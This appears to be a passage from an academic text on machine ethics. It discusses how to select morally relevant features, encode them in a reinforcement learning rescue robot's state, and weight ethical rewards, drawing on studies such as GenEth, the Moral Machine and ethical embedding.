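A degree of harm doesn't show who would be harmed. In the driving example, "prevention of imminent harm to persons" refers to a passenger in Case 3, a driver alone in a car in Case 4 and a pedestrian in Case 6. Who is at risk could matter morally. Many people would let a racing driver on an empty track risk her own life, but would want the car to stop her from running over a spectator. If the two risks had the same degree, the cases would have the same numbers but opposite verdicts. The ethicist could resolve the contradiction only by splitting the feature into harm to the driver and harm to others.

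In later work on GenEth, some duties name the person affected. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot with seven duties, including minimising "harm to patient" and maximising "good to patient". The robot reduces its situation to ten true-or-false perceptions, such as whether the patient has refused medication. A decision tree, which the programmers derived from an ethicist's examples, uses these perceptions to score each action on each duty. The ethicist may well have considered who would suffer, but the principle uses only the scores.

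This works as long as there is one patient. In the bridge dilemma, a single score for harm to persons can let the danger to one person cancel out the rescue of the other, so crossing appears to affect nobody. Separate features for "harm to the person on the bridge" and "harm to the person in the water" would prevent this, but they would not cover a third person. Features named after classes also multiply quickly. Protecting three kinds of entity separately against harm, neglect and unfair treatment takes nine features.

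In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed such systems and found no settled answer to this problem. One program for unmanned aircraft treats "do not collide with people" and "do not collide with aircraft" as separate features, although both concern safety. Dennis and Fisher ask whether features should form a hierarchy, with safety at the top and the safety of particular groups below it. They also note that GenEth's features for a care robot range from "readiness", which depends mostly on battery charge, to the far more abstract "good".

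### Features from public judgements

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, gathered 39.61 million decisions through a website. Visitors saw a self-driving car about to crash and chose which of two groups to spare. The scenarios varied nine factors:

- whether the characters were humans or pets, and how many there were
- their age, sex, fitness and social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
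- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, averaged over the other factors. The researchers chose the nine factors in advance, so the data cannot show whether another factor matters more. The visitors were also self-selected, and the scenarios stated every character's identity and fate with certainty, although no car could identify people or predict their fates with certainty.

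Using the same website's data, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, infer the weights that people place on abstract traits. They describe each outcome by a vector $\Theta$, which counts the characters of each type who would survive and includes facts such as how many are crossing on red. A matrix $A$ of zeros and ones converts these counts into traits. Two old men and an old woman, for instance, give a count of 3 for "old". The value of the outcome is

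$$u(\Theta) = w^{\top} A\,\Theta ,$$

where $w$ contains one weight for each trait. The probability that a person chooses to swerve is

$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(\Theta_1) - u(\Theta_0))}} ,$$

where $\Theta_1$ is the outcome of swerving and $\Theta_0$ that of staying on course. Suppose that swerving saves a female doctor and staying saves an ordinary man, and that "female" has a weight of 0.2 and "doctor" a weight of 0.5. (These weights are invented.) If the two characters differ in no other trait with a weight, the probability of swerving is about 0.67.

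A visitor normally judged only thirteen scenarios, which is very little evidence for so many weights. Kim and colleagues therefore assume that each person's weights vary around those of a group, such as a country, so that other members' answers help to estimate them. They fitted the model to eight answers from each person and predicted the other five. Its accuracy kept improving as the group grew, up to 128 people, and it did better than three simpler models. Weighting traits also predicted choices better than weighting each type of character.

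Kim and colleagues fixed the matrix themselves, although they suggest that later models could learn it. The matrix determines which traits can have a weight, as the ethicist does in GenEth by naming features. GenEth records how much harm an action does but not who suffers it. Kim and colleagues do record who is at risk, but death is the only harm they include.

Public data also make contradictions harder to interpret, because people who see the same scenario often disagree. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a statistical method of searching for missing features. They fitted both a neural network and a simple model with named features to about 15 million Moral Machine decisions. They then examined the scenarios where the two models' predictions differed most to look for a feature that the simple model lacked.

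They used the network as the benchmark because the raw data can mislead. In one scenario, over 99 per cent of 649 participants chose to kill four humans and spare a dog and three cats. In 44 similar scenarios, between 11.3 and 25.5 per cent of participants chose to kill the humans. Changing the simple model to fit the first result would have meant adding a feature to explain noise.

Agrawal and colleagues found the first real gap between the simple model and people's choices in cases where humans were crossing illegally in front of the car while an animal crossed legally on the other side. The model deducted points for breaking the law and for making the car swerve, so it often predicted that people would spare the animal, but most people spared the human. The researchers added a rule that favours humans over animals, and found that it failed for criminals. In a follow-up experiment that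 set humans against dogs, participants saved criminals 11 to 28 per cent less often than they saved other people.

### Predictive traits and relevant traits

Awad and colleagues found that people preferred to spare characters of higher social status, especially in countries with more economic inequality. A machine that copied people's judgements would favour executives over homeless people and protect criminals less than other humans. Social rank helps to predict what people choose, but that does not make it morally relevant, because their choices may be biased.

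Many people who make such choices do not endorse them. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) asked 2,352 people in Britain and the United States how self-driving cars should treat different groups. Of those who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent favoured saving women. Of those who could also choose to treat both equally, 97.9 per cent did so. In a second study, 84.7 per cent wanted cars to ignore social status.

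In a reply published with Bigman and Gray's comment, the Moral Machine researchers objected that the wording favoured equality because the unequal options mentioned killing and the equal one did not. They also cited data from 585,531 visitors who had set sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The slider settings still showed strong preferences for humans, larger numbers, the young and the law-abiding. They clearly differed from the scenario results only on social status, where people had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but set the slider to equal treatment. Both sides' evidence thus counts against social status as a relevant feature, but the two sides disagree about age.

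Ethicists' verdicts are also judgements, come from far fewer people, and can share a bias. But ethicists can explain which fact they relied on, and others can test the explanation. Kim and colleagues, for example, describe a doctor as a rare and valuable member of society who contributes to its welfare. If that is why people save her, the relevant fact is how much others depend on her, and "doctor" is only a rough sign of it. We can test this explanation by changing a person's occupation while holding constant how much others depend on them. If it is right, a retired doctor should have no priority over a retired bus driver when nobody depends on either.

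Age may also be a proxy for another fact, such as the years of life that someone would lose. A designer who favors the young for this reason should record expected years instead, if the machine could estimate them, and should accept that a dying child may have fewer left than a healthy adult. It is hard to find any such fact behind social rank. If an executive and a homeless man have the same number of years to live and the same number of people depending on them, nothing seems to justify saving the executive first.

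Even if a feature passes this test, it may be wrong for a machine to use it. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving prohibited classifying people by personal characteristics in unavoidable accidents. According to the law firm Hunton, the rule gives age, gender and physical or mental condition as examples. Someone who thinks a child has more to lose can still object to cars sorting pedestrians by age, because the cars might do it badly.

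### Features that change direction

In both GenEth and the model by Kim and colleagues, a feature always counts in the same direction. GenEth's clauses contain only lower bounds, so a higher score on a duty can never make an action less preferable. In Kim and colleagues' model, each person's weight for a trait has the same sign in every scenario.

The philosopher Jonathan Dancy rejects this assumption. According to his view, known as particularism, a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. Having borrowed a book from a friend is normally a reason to give it back to her, but it no longer is if you learn that she stole it from a library. Enjoyment usually counts in favour of an activity, but a torturer's enjoyment makes the torture worse. If Dancy is right, no finite list of features that always count the same way will give the correct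 verdict in every case.

Generalists, who think that morality rests on general principles, reply that such examples describe the feature too loosely. In their view, returning things to their rightful owners always counts in favour of an action, and so does innocent enjoyment. They also think a principle can state its own exceptions. For example, a rule about keeping promises can exclude promises made under coercion. Particularists answer that the exceptions have exceptions, and that we can tell when the list is complete only by using good judgement.

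GenEth compares two actions by subtracting their scores on each feature, and this format gives a concrete example of the dispute. Suppose two acts of torture are equally cruel, but the torturer enjoys only one. Most people would call the joyless one less bad. If pleasure is the only feature, that judgment contradicts the verdict that a pleasant walk is better than a dull one. Adding cruelty as a feature does not help, because both acts have the same score for it and the difference is zero. The same happens to any fact about the surroundings that is true whichever action the agent chooses. To distinguish the torture case from the walk, the ethicist has to add a compound feature, "enjoyment of cruelty", which is the generalist's remedy.

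The more ordinary norms vary with context, the more often a designer needs compound features. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, a conference paper, reports initial research in which people said what one should do in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path. Of the norms they gave, 95 per cent were specific to the scene. The paper therefore proposes attaching each norm to both an action and a context, with a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (required). Many of these norms are manners, such as keeping quiet in a library, and manners probably vary more with context than the duty to rescue someone does.

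The Moral Machine data contain a subtler example, in which a feature changes in strength but not in direction. Participants counted illegal crossing against pedestrians, but less when the group was all children than when an adult was with them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children who do not realise they are doing wrong, so "knowingly breaking the law" may describe what matters better than "crossing illegally". This fits the generalist's reply, although one example cannot show that every such change has a neat explanation.

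According to Anderson and Anderson, Marcello Guarini used a neural network in 2006 to classify acts of killing and allowing to die as acceptable or unacceptable, based on their motives and consequences. He was testing whether a machine could make these judgments without principles. Dancy had suggested that such networks might show how someone could learn morality from cases alone. Guarini concluded that a network can classify some cases without using explicit principles, but that principles best explain how people revise their classifications. Someone had already chosen the features, however, because the network received motives and consequences as inputs.

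For designers, particularism mainly implies that a list of features from one setting may fail in another, not that they should abandon such lists. A robot that works only on one bridge will meet fewer exceptions than one that also works in hospitals and libraries.

### A procedure for building the list

Designers can combine these methods into a procedure:

1. **List.** They write down the facts that might matter, including who is affected and how, and give a reason for each.
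2. **Collect verdicts.** They ask several people with different views to judge pairs of actions in particular situations, including rare and serious ones. Equal treatment should always be an available answer.
3. **Search for contradictions.** They look for situations that have the same description and opposite verdicts. Before changing the list, they ask the judges to reconsider, in case one verdict was a mistake.
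4. **Add.** If both verdicts stand, they look for the fact that explains the difference, and add a feature, divide an existing one or refine its scale. They then vary that fact alone in a new case to check that it changes the verdict.
5. **Stop.** They collect verdicts on fresh situations and finish when these no longer produce contradictions.

On the river, the label "a person is drowning" does not distinguish a drowning dog from empty water. If the judges want the robot to stop for the dog, the designers might add "a dog is in the water". That label creates another contradiction, because some dogs are only swimming after a stick. Replacing it with "a dog is drowning" resolves both contradictions.

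The last step needs a number. A fresh situation provides a test only if its description matches one already on record, since otherwise there is nothing for its verdict to contradict. If at least one in twenty such matches were contradictory, the probability of seeing 60 in a row without a contradiction would be at most

$$0.95^{60} \approx 0.046 .$$

Sixty matches in a row are therefore fair evidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent, if the designers draw the situations at random from those the robot will meet. A rate of 5 per cent is far too high for mistakes that could kill someone. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 matches in a row, and designers need to construct cases to test for rare dangers.

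Designers could unintentionally cheat this test by adding a feature for every awkward case, even the colour of a coat. Soon no two situations would match, and the contradictions would disappear. Too few matches suggest that the description is too detailed or the fresh batch is too small.

No list of features will predict noisy public data perfectly. Agrawal and colleagues stopped adding features when their simple model's accuracy came as close as possible to the neural network's. Four rounds of additions had raised it from 75.6 to 76.8 per cent, which equalled the network's. Even predicting the majority's choice in every scenario would have been only 80.4 per cent accurate on the same data. Meeting their criterion shows that the list predicts people's choices about as well as a flexible model can. Designers still have to remove the features, such as social rank, that predict those choices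 without justifying them.

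## Encoding entities and features in the agent's state

A list of morally relevant features has no effect on a learning agent until its designers put the features into its state. Dargasz does this for the bridge scenario by adding one vector for each person to the state of the plain delivery task:

$$s = (\mathit{pos}_a,\ \mathit{stat}_1,\ \ldots,\ \mathit{stat}_n)$$

Here $\mathit{pos}_a$ is the robot's position, and the status vector $\mathit{stat}_i$ contains person $i$'s position and how long they can stay afloat before drowning.

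The labelling function computes the labels $B$ and $D$ from these vectors. Nobody in the simulation can get out of the water unaided, so the positions are enough:

$$B \iff \text{some person is on a bridge cell}, \qquad D \iff \text{some person is on a water cell}.$$

The vectors have no entry for whether someone is a moral patient. All the patients are persons with no distinguishing attributes, so an entity has moral status in this world simply by having a vector. This works as long as programmers reserve the vectors for people. If a programmer gave a floating barrel a vector so that the robot would steer around it, the barrel would make $D$ true and the robot would set off to rescue it.

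To include animals, Dargasz proposes separate labels for drowning persons and drowning animals, plus background knowledge that both are living beings. A general duty to rescue living beings would then cover every kind, and designers could still give persons priority. Each vector would need an extra entry for the kind, giving $\mathit{stat}_i = (\mathit{kind}_i, \mathit{pos}_i, \mathit{time}_i)$. This entry should hold the kind rather than a moral weight, so that the weights stay in their separate table. If designers later correct that table, the robot may still need more training because it learned its policy under the old weights.

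### Vectors, grids, lists and labels

Designers can describe the same scene to the robot in several formats, which differ most when someone or something new arrives.

| Format | What it loses | Another person arrives | The first dog arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | anyone beyond the last slot | needs a free slot | needs an entry for kind in every slot |
| Grid with a layer for each kind | who is who | adds a mark to the layer for persons | needs a new layer |
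| List of objects | anything the detector misses | adds an item | needs a new value for kind |
| Labels only | who, where and how many | changes nothing if the label is already true | needs a new label |

Dargasz's simulation produces a fixed vector by default. Her log of risk estimates contains states such as (10, 17, 49, 49, 34), for a seven-by-seven map whose cells are numbered 0 to 48. Here the robot is on cell 10, one person is directly below it on cell 17, and another is on cell 34. The number 49 means "not on the map". It fills the two unused slots in this example, but is also used for people who have walked off the map or drowned. This doesn't matter if the robot only has to choose its next move, because it can't help anyone in any of these cases, but a robot that ought to report deaths couldn't tell from its state that anyone had died.

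Numbering the cells also makes the map harder to learn, because cells with consecutive numbers, such as 13 and 14, can lie at opposite ends of the map. The simulation can instead output a grid, an array with the shape of the map, which suits neural networks designed for images. One layer of the array can mark every cell that contains a person, however many people there are. But the array looks the same if two people swap places, so the robot can lose track of who fell in first. Giving each person a separate layer avoids this, but limits the array to a fixed number of people.

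A list of objects has one item for each entity, with its kind, position and condition. To handle lists of any length, a network can apply the same function $\phi$ to every item $x_i$ and add up the results:

$$z = \sum_i \phi(x_i).$$

The policy then chooses an action based on $z$ and the robot's own position. The order of the list makes no difference, so what the robot learns about rescuing one person applies to everyone. The sum can cause aliasing if $\phi$ produces too few numbers. For example, if $\phi$ gave only a person's distance to the east, with west counting as negative, the outputs for one person two cells east and another two cells west would sum to zero, as if nobody were there.

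A list also depends on a detector to pick out the objects. If the detector can return "unknown animal", an otter goes on the list under that label, and designers can decide beforehand what the robot should do about unknown animals. If the detector can return only "person" or "dog", it will misclassify the otter or leave it out.

With $B$ and $D$ alone, the robot has only four possible descriptions of the world, and the description doesn't change if a second person falls in. But people can easily check labels. In Dargasz's agent, the labels determine which duties apply, while the networks that steer the robot receive the positions. This combination works only if both formats cover the same entities. If a dog appears on the grid but in no label, the steering network receives the dog's exact position, but the robot has no duty to fetch it.

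### The cost of adding features

On a map of 25 cells, a robot has at most 25 possible positions, and two people who may also be off the map have at most 26 each. Each additional feature multiplies the number of possible states.

| What the state contains | Calculation | States at most |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | $25 \times 26^2$ | 16,900 |
| Positions and a five-valued timer for each person | $25 \times (26 \times 5)^2$ | 422,500 |
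| Positions, timers and two possible kinds for each | $25 \times (26 \times 5 \times 2)^2$ | 1,690,000 |

A feature with $k$ values multiplies the total number of states by $k^n$ when there are $n$ entities. The timer multiplies it by 25 for two people and by 625 for four. With six actions, an agent that learns a separate value for each action in each state would have to learn over ten million values for the last row of the table.

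Most of these states cannot occur. Suppose the map is a 5 × 5 square whose middle row is a river with four water cells and one bridge cell. A timer matters only in the water, so a person has 21 dry positions, $4 \times 5 = 20$ combinations of water cell and timer, and one position off the map, for a total of 42 possibilities. If the robot stays on dry cells, there are $21 \times 42^2 = 37{,}044$ states. If the two people are also interchangeable, the total drops to 18,963, not many more than in the first row of the table, which leaves out timers. Designers should therefore look for impossible and equivalent states before they drop a morally relevant feature to save space.

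Methods that work through every state become impractical in larger worlds. Dargasz tried a nine-by-nine map with three bridges and four people. On this map, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' algorithm for calculating how heavily moral rewards must count exceeded her two-hour limit. Her own agent uses neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one state to similar ones. It collected 568 rescue rewards in the 577 test episodes in which someone fell in.

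A real river is continuous, not divided into cells. *Background knowledge and State of the Art*, a survey chapter on machine ethics, notes that most research in the field uses discrete descriptions, perhaps because AI techniques handle them easily. In its example, an agent decides how much energy to consume and how much to buy, each from 0 to 1,000 watt-hours. In steps of one watt-hour, there are about a million combinations. A square 100 metres wide also has a million positions if the robot measures to the nearest 10 centimetres. A network can take the coordinates as numbers, which avoids listing every combination. The chapter also suggests replacing some labels with measurements, such as an index of inequality in place of "the situation is fair". Similarly, "six seconds left" is more useful than "in danger" in the river example.

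### The price of a hidden timer

In her experiments, Dargasz hid the drowning timers from the robot to make the conditions more realistic. Without the timers, the robot may let someone drown whom it could have saved. For example, two people are in the water on opposite sides of the robot, each two steps away. One will drown after 2 steps and the other after 6. The robot saves anyone it reaches by their last step, and pulling them out takes no extra time.

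If the robot can observe the timers, it goes to the more urgent person first and arrives at step 2. Crossing to the other side takes four steps, so it arrives there at step 6 and saves both. If it cannot observe the timers, it has to guess. When it guesses wrong, it saves the person with more time and returns at step 6 to find that the other drowned four steps ago. If the urgent person is equally likely to be on either side, it saves on average

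$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 1.5 \text{ people}.$$

More training cannot improve this average, because the robot observes the same thing in both cases. Without the timer, it saves half a life fewer on average in each emergency of this kind. The timer would make no difference if both people had 6 steps left, because the robot could save them in either order, or if both had 2, because it could save only one. The harm from omitting a feature therefore depends on how often that feature would change the best action. Designers can estimate this harm by running a simulation with and without the feature.

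The robot can recover some of the loss by using indirect evidence. Dargasz points out that frantic movements may mean a person has little time left, while calm behaviour suggests more. If such signs identify the urgent person with probability $q$, the robot saves $2q + (1-q) = 1 + q$ people on average. Signs that are right eight times out of ten would raise the average from 1.5 to 1.8.

If everyone takes the same time to drown, as in most of her simulations, a robot with memory doesn't need the timer, because it can work out who will drown first if it saw both people fall in. The program that gives the robot moral feedback treats rescuing whoever fell in first as correct, but the robot's networks receive no record of when anyone fell. Her rescue network learned to go to the nearest person instead. She attributes this to the reward, but a better reward would not have been enough in general,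 because the network would still have had no reliable way to tell who fell in first.

In another version, each person in the water drowns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The time someone has already spent there doesn't affect what happens next, so the state doesn't need a timer. It does need one for real swimmers, because they tire.

A hidden value that never changes can shape an agent's policy without appearing in its state. For comparison, Dargasz trained an agent purely on rewards in a world where people always drowned after 15 steps. It learned to wait for the bridge to clear and still arrive in time. In 1,000 test episodes it pushed nobody in, and it collected 874 rescue rewards in the 874 episodes in which someone fell. She thinks it had probably learned the hidden drowning time, which she counts as overfitting, or learning a peculiarity of the training world. If the water turned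 colder and people lasted only eight steps, the agent's state would contain no sign that it needed to hurry.

### Promises and consent

Some morally relevant facts cannot be observed in the present scene. A person on a narrow bridge may have told a robot to squeeze past or asked it to wait. The positions are the same in both cases, but squeezing past wrongs the person only if they asked the robot to wait. A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ based only on positions gives the same reward in both cases, so it cannot represent this difference. The positions do not have the Markov property here, because what the robot should do also depends on what the person said earlier.

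Designers can restore the property by adding a record $m$ to the state and a rule $U$ for updating it:

$$m_{t+1} = U(m_t, s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The agent then chooses its action based on $s_t$ and $m_t$. This works if the record keeps everything from the past that still affects rewards or later events, and if the state contained each of those facts at the time. For consent, the robot has to hear and understand the person's answer when they give it. Keeping the whole history would always be enough, but long histories are almost never identical, so the robot would hardly ever be in the same state twice. Designers should therefore look for the smallest record that still meets the first condition.

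Adding one yes-or-no entry for each person's consent increases the number of states in the small map from 16,900 to 67,600. One entry per person is still too crude, because consent covers a particular act and people can withdraw it. For example, someone who lets the robot squeeze past has not agreed to be shoved. Each consent record also has to stay linked to the right person. If the grid has one layer for everybody, two people could swap places and the robot might squeeze past the one who had refused.

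Reward machines, a technique that Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues developed, keep the record in a small diagram. The diagram has a few memory states, labels trigger the moves between them, and the reward can depend on the current one. Suppose the robot promises someone on the northern shore that it will come back after its delivery:

| Memory state | Event | Next memory state |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | the robot promises to return | Promise outstanding |
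| Promise outstanding | the robot returns in time | No promise |
| Promise outstanding | the person releases it from the promise | No promise |
| Promise outstanding | the deadline passes | Promise broken |
| Promise broken | the robot apologises | No promise |

The positions and the memory state together are Markov again, provided the state also includes the remaining time. Anyone can read the diagram and check that the robot will not forget. But designers have to foresee the relevant events, and each promise needs its own copy, so five promises have $3^5 = 243$ combinations of memory states. A recurrent neural network, which passes a set of numbers from each step to the next, can learn what to remember without a diagram. But it will tend to keep only what improved its reward in training, and it is hard to check whether those numbers record a particular promise.

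### Responsibility for harm

If the robot pushes someone into the river, the resulting positions may be the same as if the person had slipped. Many people would say that the robot owes more to someone it has pushed. Dargasz's rescue network sent the robot first to a person it had just pushed in, but only because that person was nearest. Nothing in the state would have allowed the network to prioritize them if they had been further away.

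*Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation* (Herlau, 2022) presents a method for teaching agents to avoid responsibility for harm, using a record of who did what. In one example, a camper in a dry forest chooses between a safe campsite worth 10 points and an unsafe one worth 20. The unsafe site is worth more because it is easier to reach, but a campfire there will burn down the forest, which subtracts 100 points. A pyromaniac will burn the forest down sooner or later even if the camper chooses the safe site. The camper's total is therefore −90 for the safe site and −80 for the unsafe one, so an ordinary learning agent chooses the unsafe one.

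Herlau's method starts from a causal diagram, which a designer supplies, with variables for the camper's act, the pyromaniac's act and the fire. The two acts start with a default value. Once an event changes one of these values, it stays fixed until the end of the episode:

$$u_k(t) = \begin{cases} u_k(t-1) & \text{if it has already changed from its default}\\ h_k(s_t) & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

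where $h_k$ reads the value from the present state. At the end, the method works out which acts were actual causes of the fire. Asking whether the forest would have survived without the camper's fire is not enough, since the pyromaniac would have burned it anyway. By that simple test, which Lindner and Bentzen use in their model of Kant's rule, neither of two fire-raisers would be a cause if each fire was enough to destroy the forest. Herlau uses a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, which also considers what would have happened if the pyromaniac had done nothing. In that case the forest would have burned only because of the unsafe campfire, so the campfire counts as a cause. The same reasoning applies to the pyromaniac.

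The method then has to decide which causes to blame on the agent. It measures how much the agent's action brought the cause forward:

$$\text{blame} = 1 - \frac{T(s,a)}{T^{+}(s)},$$

where $T(s,a)$ is the expected number of steps until the event after action $a$, and $T^{+}(s)$ is the longest delay the agent could have achieved, taking its earlier opportunities into account. If an action makes something happen in one step when the agent could have put it off for ten, the blame is 0.9. Behaving well afterwards does not remove the blame, unless it makes the situation safe again. The penalty for the fire is the highest blame for any of its causes, multiplied by the 100 points.

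With this penalty, agents learned to camp safely. They averaged about −90 on the original points, against −80 for the ordinary agent. The estimated blame was 0.989 for the agent's own unsafe fire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's. When the agent's actions sometimes had no effect, the blame for its own fire fell to 0.741, even though the choice was no better than before. The measure therefore seems to depend partly on how quickly harm follows. Herlau calls this view of blame rudimentary.

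The evidence comes from a single toy problem, and the designer has to anticipate every way of causing harm and include it in the diagram. The method also puts the causal record into the final reward, while the agent chooses its actions from the ordinary state. This can teach a robot not to push people. But a robot that has already pushed someone, and ought to help them first or apologise, needs the record in its state while it acts.

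### Uncertainty about who is there

So far the robot has known where people are and what they are. On a real river it has a camera image of a dark shape, which may be a person or a log. It can represent this uncertainty as a belief, a probability for each possibility, and use Bayes' rule to update the belief after each observation $o$:

$$b'(\text{person}) = \frac{P(o \mid \text{person})\, b(\text{person})}{P(o \mid \text{person})\, b(\text{person}) + P(o \mid \text{log})\, b(\text{log})}.$$

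Suppose that one shape in ten is a person, and that the detector returns "person" for 90 per cent of people and 20 per cent of logs. After one "person" result, the probability of a person rises from 0.1 to 0.33, and after a second, to 0.69. If the first result is "log" instead, the probability falls to 0.014.

When the robot is unsure, its choice should depend on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose it loses 1 point for a short delay and 1,000 for a death. It should then accept the delay whenever the probability of preventing a death is above 0.001. If the shape is in the water, the robot should set off at once and keep looking on the way, because stopping could be fatal. A person two steps away with 2 steps left will drown if the robot stops for one step to get a better picture. If the shape is on the bridge and a push would probably kill a person there, the robot should wait.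 With these figures, the probability drops below 0.001 after three "log" results in a row, and the robot may then cross.

This calculation assumes that each result is independent evidence. Three pictures of the same reflection from the same angle may all be wrong for the same reason, so the robot should try to look from somewhere else. If it knows that someone is drowning on one side, sees only a shape on the other, and can save only one, it should go to the person.

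Labels can hide this kind of doubt. Dargasz's agent reasons only with statements that are true or false, not with probabilities. If designers set $D$ to true when a person in the water is more likely than not, a probability of 0.33 makes it false, and the robot continues its delivery. They could add the label "there may be a person in the water" and make it true when the probability is above 0.001, but the robot would make many unnecessary trips to look at logs. Designers have to choose this threshold openly, because it determines how much the robot delays deliveries to avoid missing someone.

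The agent should also keep its uncertainty about what the shape is separate from its uncertainty about what gives an entity moral status. Suppose the shape has a 0.4 probability of being a person, 0.3 of being a dog and 0.3 of being a log. With the earlier figure of 0.285 for a dog, the shape's expected weight is $0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.285 \approx 0.49$. A closer look can change the three probabilities, but it can't improve the estimate of how much a dog counts.

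The robot may also have no evidence that someone is there, for instance because they are behind a pillar. A list of detected objects would omit them, but a grid can store the probability that each cell contains a person, including cells the robot cannot see. Dargasz's simulation can limit the robot's view to a window around it. If designers fill the cells outside such a window with zeros, the robot receives the same input for a cell with nobody in it as for a cell it has not seen. A separate value for unseen cells distinguishes the two, so the robot can learn to check behind the pillar before it crosses.

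## Turning the features into rewards

A reinforcement learning robot that records that someone is drowning also needs a reward function that makes it go to help. Designers therefore decide how many points to add or subtract for each morally relevant feature, and how those points compare with the points for the delivery.

### From one number to several

The simplest method is to add all the rewards together. For the bridge, Dargasz sketches rewards of 1 for reaching the goal, −1 for pushing someone into the water and 1 for having rescued everyone, and the robot receives only their sum.

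That sum can give morally different behavior the same total. Leaving discounting aside, a robot that pushes someone in and then delivers its package ends with 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a robot that stands idle all day. A robot that pushes someone in, pulls them out and then delivers ends with 1, the same as a robot that delivers without touching anyone. The sum also settles moral conflicts without anyone stating a rule for them. Dargasz points out that whether the robot pushes one person off the bridge to save several others depends only on which expected total is larger. If the designers gave one point for each person saved, the robot would push one to save two.

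Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a single reward may be a poor way to align an agent when values or stakeholders conflict, and they recommend a vector of rewards instead. Each transition then produces several numbers,

$$\vec{R}(s,a,s') = (r_1, \ldots, r_n),$$

one for each objective. Dargasz's simulation can return separate rewards for delivery, rescue and pushing, in that order. Delivering after a push then gives (1, 0, −1) and standing idle gives (0, 0, 0), so the two no longer look alike.

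A policy now has a vector of expected returns, and one policy may be better on delivery while another is better on rescue. Designers can choose between them with a scalarisation function, usually a weighted sum, which turns the vector into one number. They can also compute every policy that would be best under some scalarisation function and let people choose among those. With a weighted sum, the robot again trains on a single number, but the trade-offs are now a short list of weights that people can read and change.

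### The ethical embedding

Designers who set these weights by guesswork have no guarantee that the robot will learn to behave well. Rodríguez Soto (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, proposes calculating them, so that ethical behaviour is provably in the agent's own best interest. Dargasz applied this method, called ethical embedding, to the bridge. It uses three reward functions:

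- $R_0$ is the reward for the agent's own task, such as the delivery.
- $R_N$ is zero or negative and penalises violations of norms.
- $R_E$ is zero or positive and rewards praiseworthy actions.

The last two are separate because some actions are good without being duties. In one of Rodríguez Soto's examples, the public civility game, an agent finds garbage blocking its path. If it throws the garbage at another agent, it breaks a norm and loses a point. Carrying the garbage to a bin is praiseworthy and earns a point. If the agent tosses it aside where it hits nobody, it neither gains nor loses points.

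A policy is ethically optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from $R_N + R_E$. The agent trains on

$$R_0 + w\,(R_N + R_E),$$

and the task is to find the smallest weight $w$ above which every policy that maximises this sum is ethically optimal. The weight should be small so that it interferes with the agent's own task as little as possible.

In a hypothetical example, the robot has three policies. The direct route has an own return of 10 but involves pushing someone, so its ethical return is −1. A detour has an own return of 7 and an ethical return of 0. Rescuing someone on the way has an own return of 2 and an ethical return of 1. Adding $w$ times the ethical return to the own return gives totals of $10 - w$, $7$ and $2 + w$.

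| Weight | Direct route | Detour | Rescue | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 7 | 4 | direct route |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 6 | detour |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 8 | rescue |

If the weight is above 3, the detour beats the direct route, and if it is above 5, the rescue beats the detour. At 5 the detour and the rescue tie, so the designers have to set the weight slightly higher, for instance to 5.1.

With thousands of policies, comparing them all in this way would take too long. The algorithm first discards every policy that is not the best for any positive weight. It then needs only the two remaining policies with the highest ethical returns. If the better of them has own return $V_0^*$ and ethical return $V_e^*$, and the runner-up has $V_0'$ and $V_e'$, the threshold is

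$$\frac{V_0' - V_0^*}{V_e^* - V_e'} = \frac{7-2}{1-0} = 5 .$$

Policies that are never the best at any weight have to be discarded before the threshold is calculated. For example, if the detour had an own return of only 5, it would never be the best policy, but comparing it with the rescue would give a threshold of 3. At a weight of 3.5, the robot would still push someone, because the direct route would total 6.5 and the rescue 5.5. With the detour discarded, the rescue is compared with the direct route, which gives the correct threshold of 4.

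### What the weight depends on

For one version of the bridge, Dargasz calculated a threshold of 0.53 when the robot always started in the same place. The threshold rose to 3.56 when she required ethically optimal behaviour from every state. In the hardest state, the robot was about to deliver its package and had to turn back to rescue people. She trained her agent with a weight of 3.45, which was slightly too low for the guarantee to strictly cover that state.

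Discounting helps to explain why turning back needs such a large weight. Suppose the robot can deliver on the next step, which is worth 1 and ends the episode. Or it can turn back, rescue someone on the tenth step and deliver on the twentieth. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value Dargasz used in training, the weight has to exceed

$$\frac{1 - 0.9^{19}}{0.9^{9}} \approx 2.2 .$$

With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight would only need to exceed about 0.19. The life at stake is the same in both cases, so the weight doesn't measure how much a rescue matters morally. Designers who change the discount factor to make training easier also have to recalculate the weight.

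The proof depends on some demanding assumptions. Dargasz notes that the algorithm requires each action to lead to one definite next state. It also needs a list of every possible state, which she had to estimate by sampling. In a world with chance events, the algorithm would need far more computation and the guarantee would no longer hold. Even in a predictable world, the guarantee covers only an agent that learns the optimal policy or one close enough to it.

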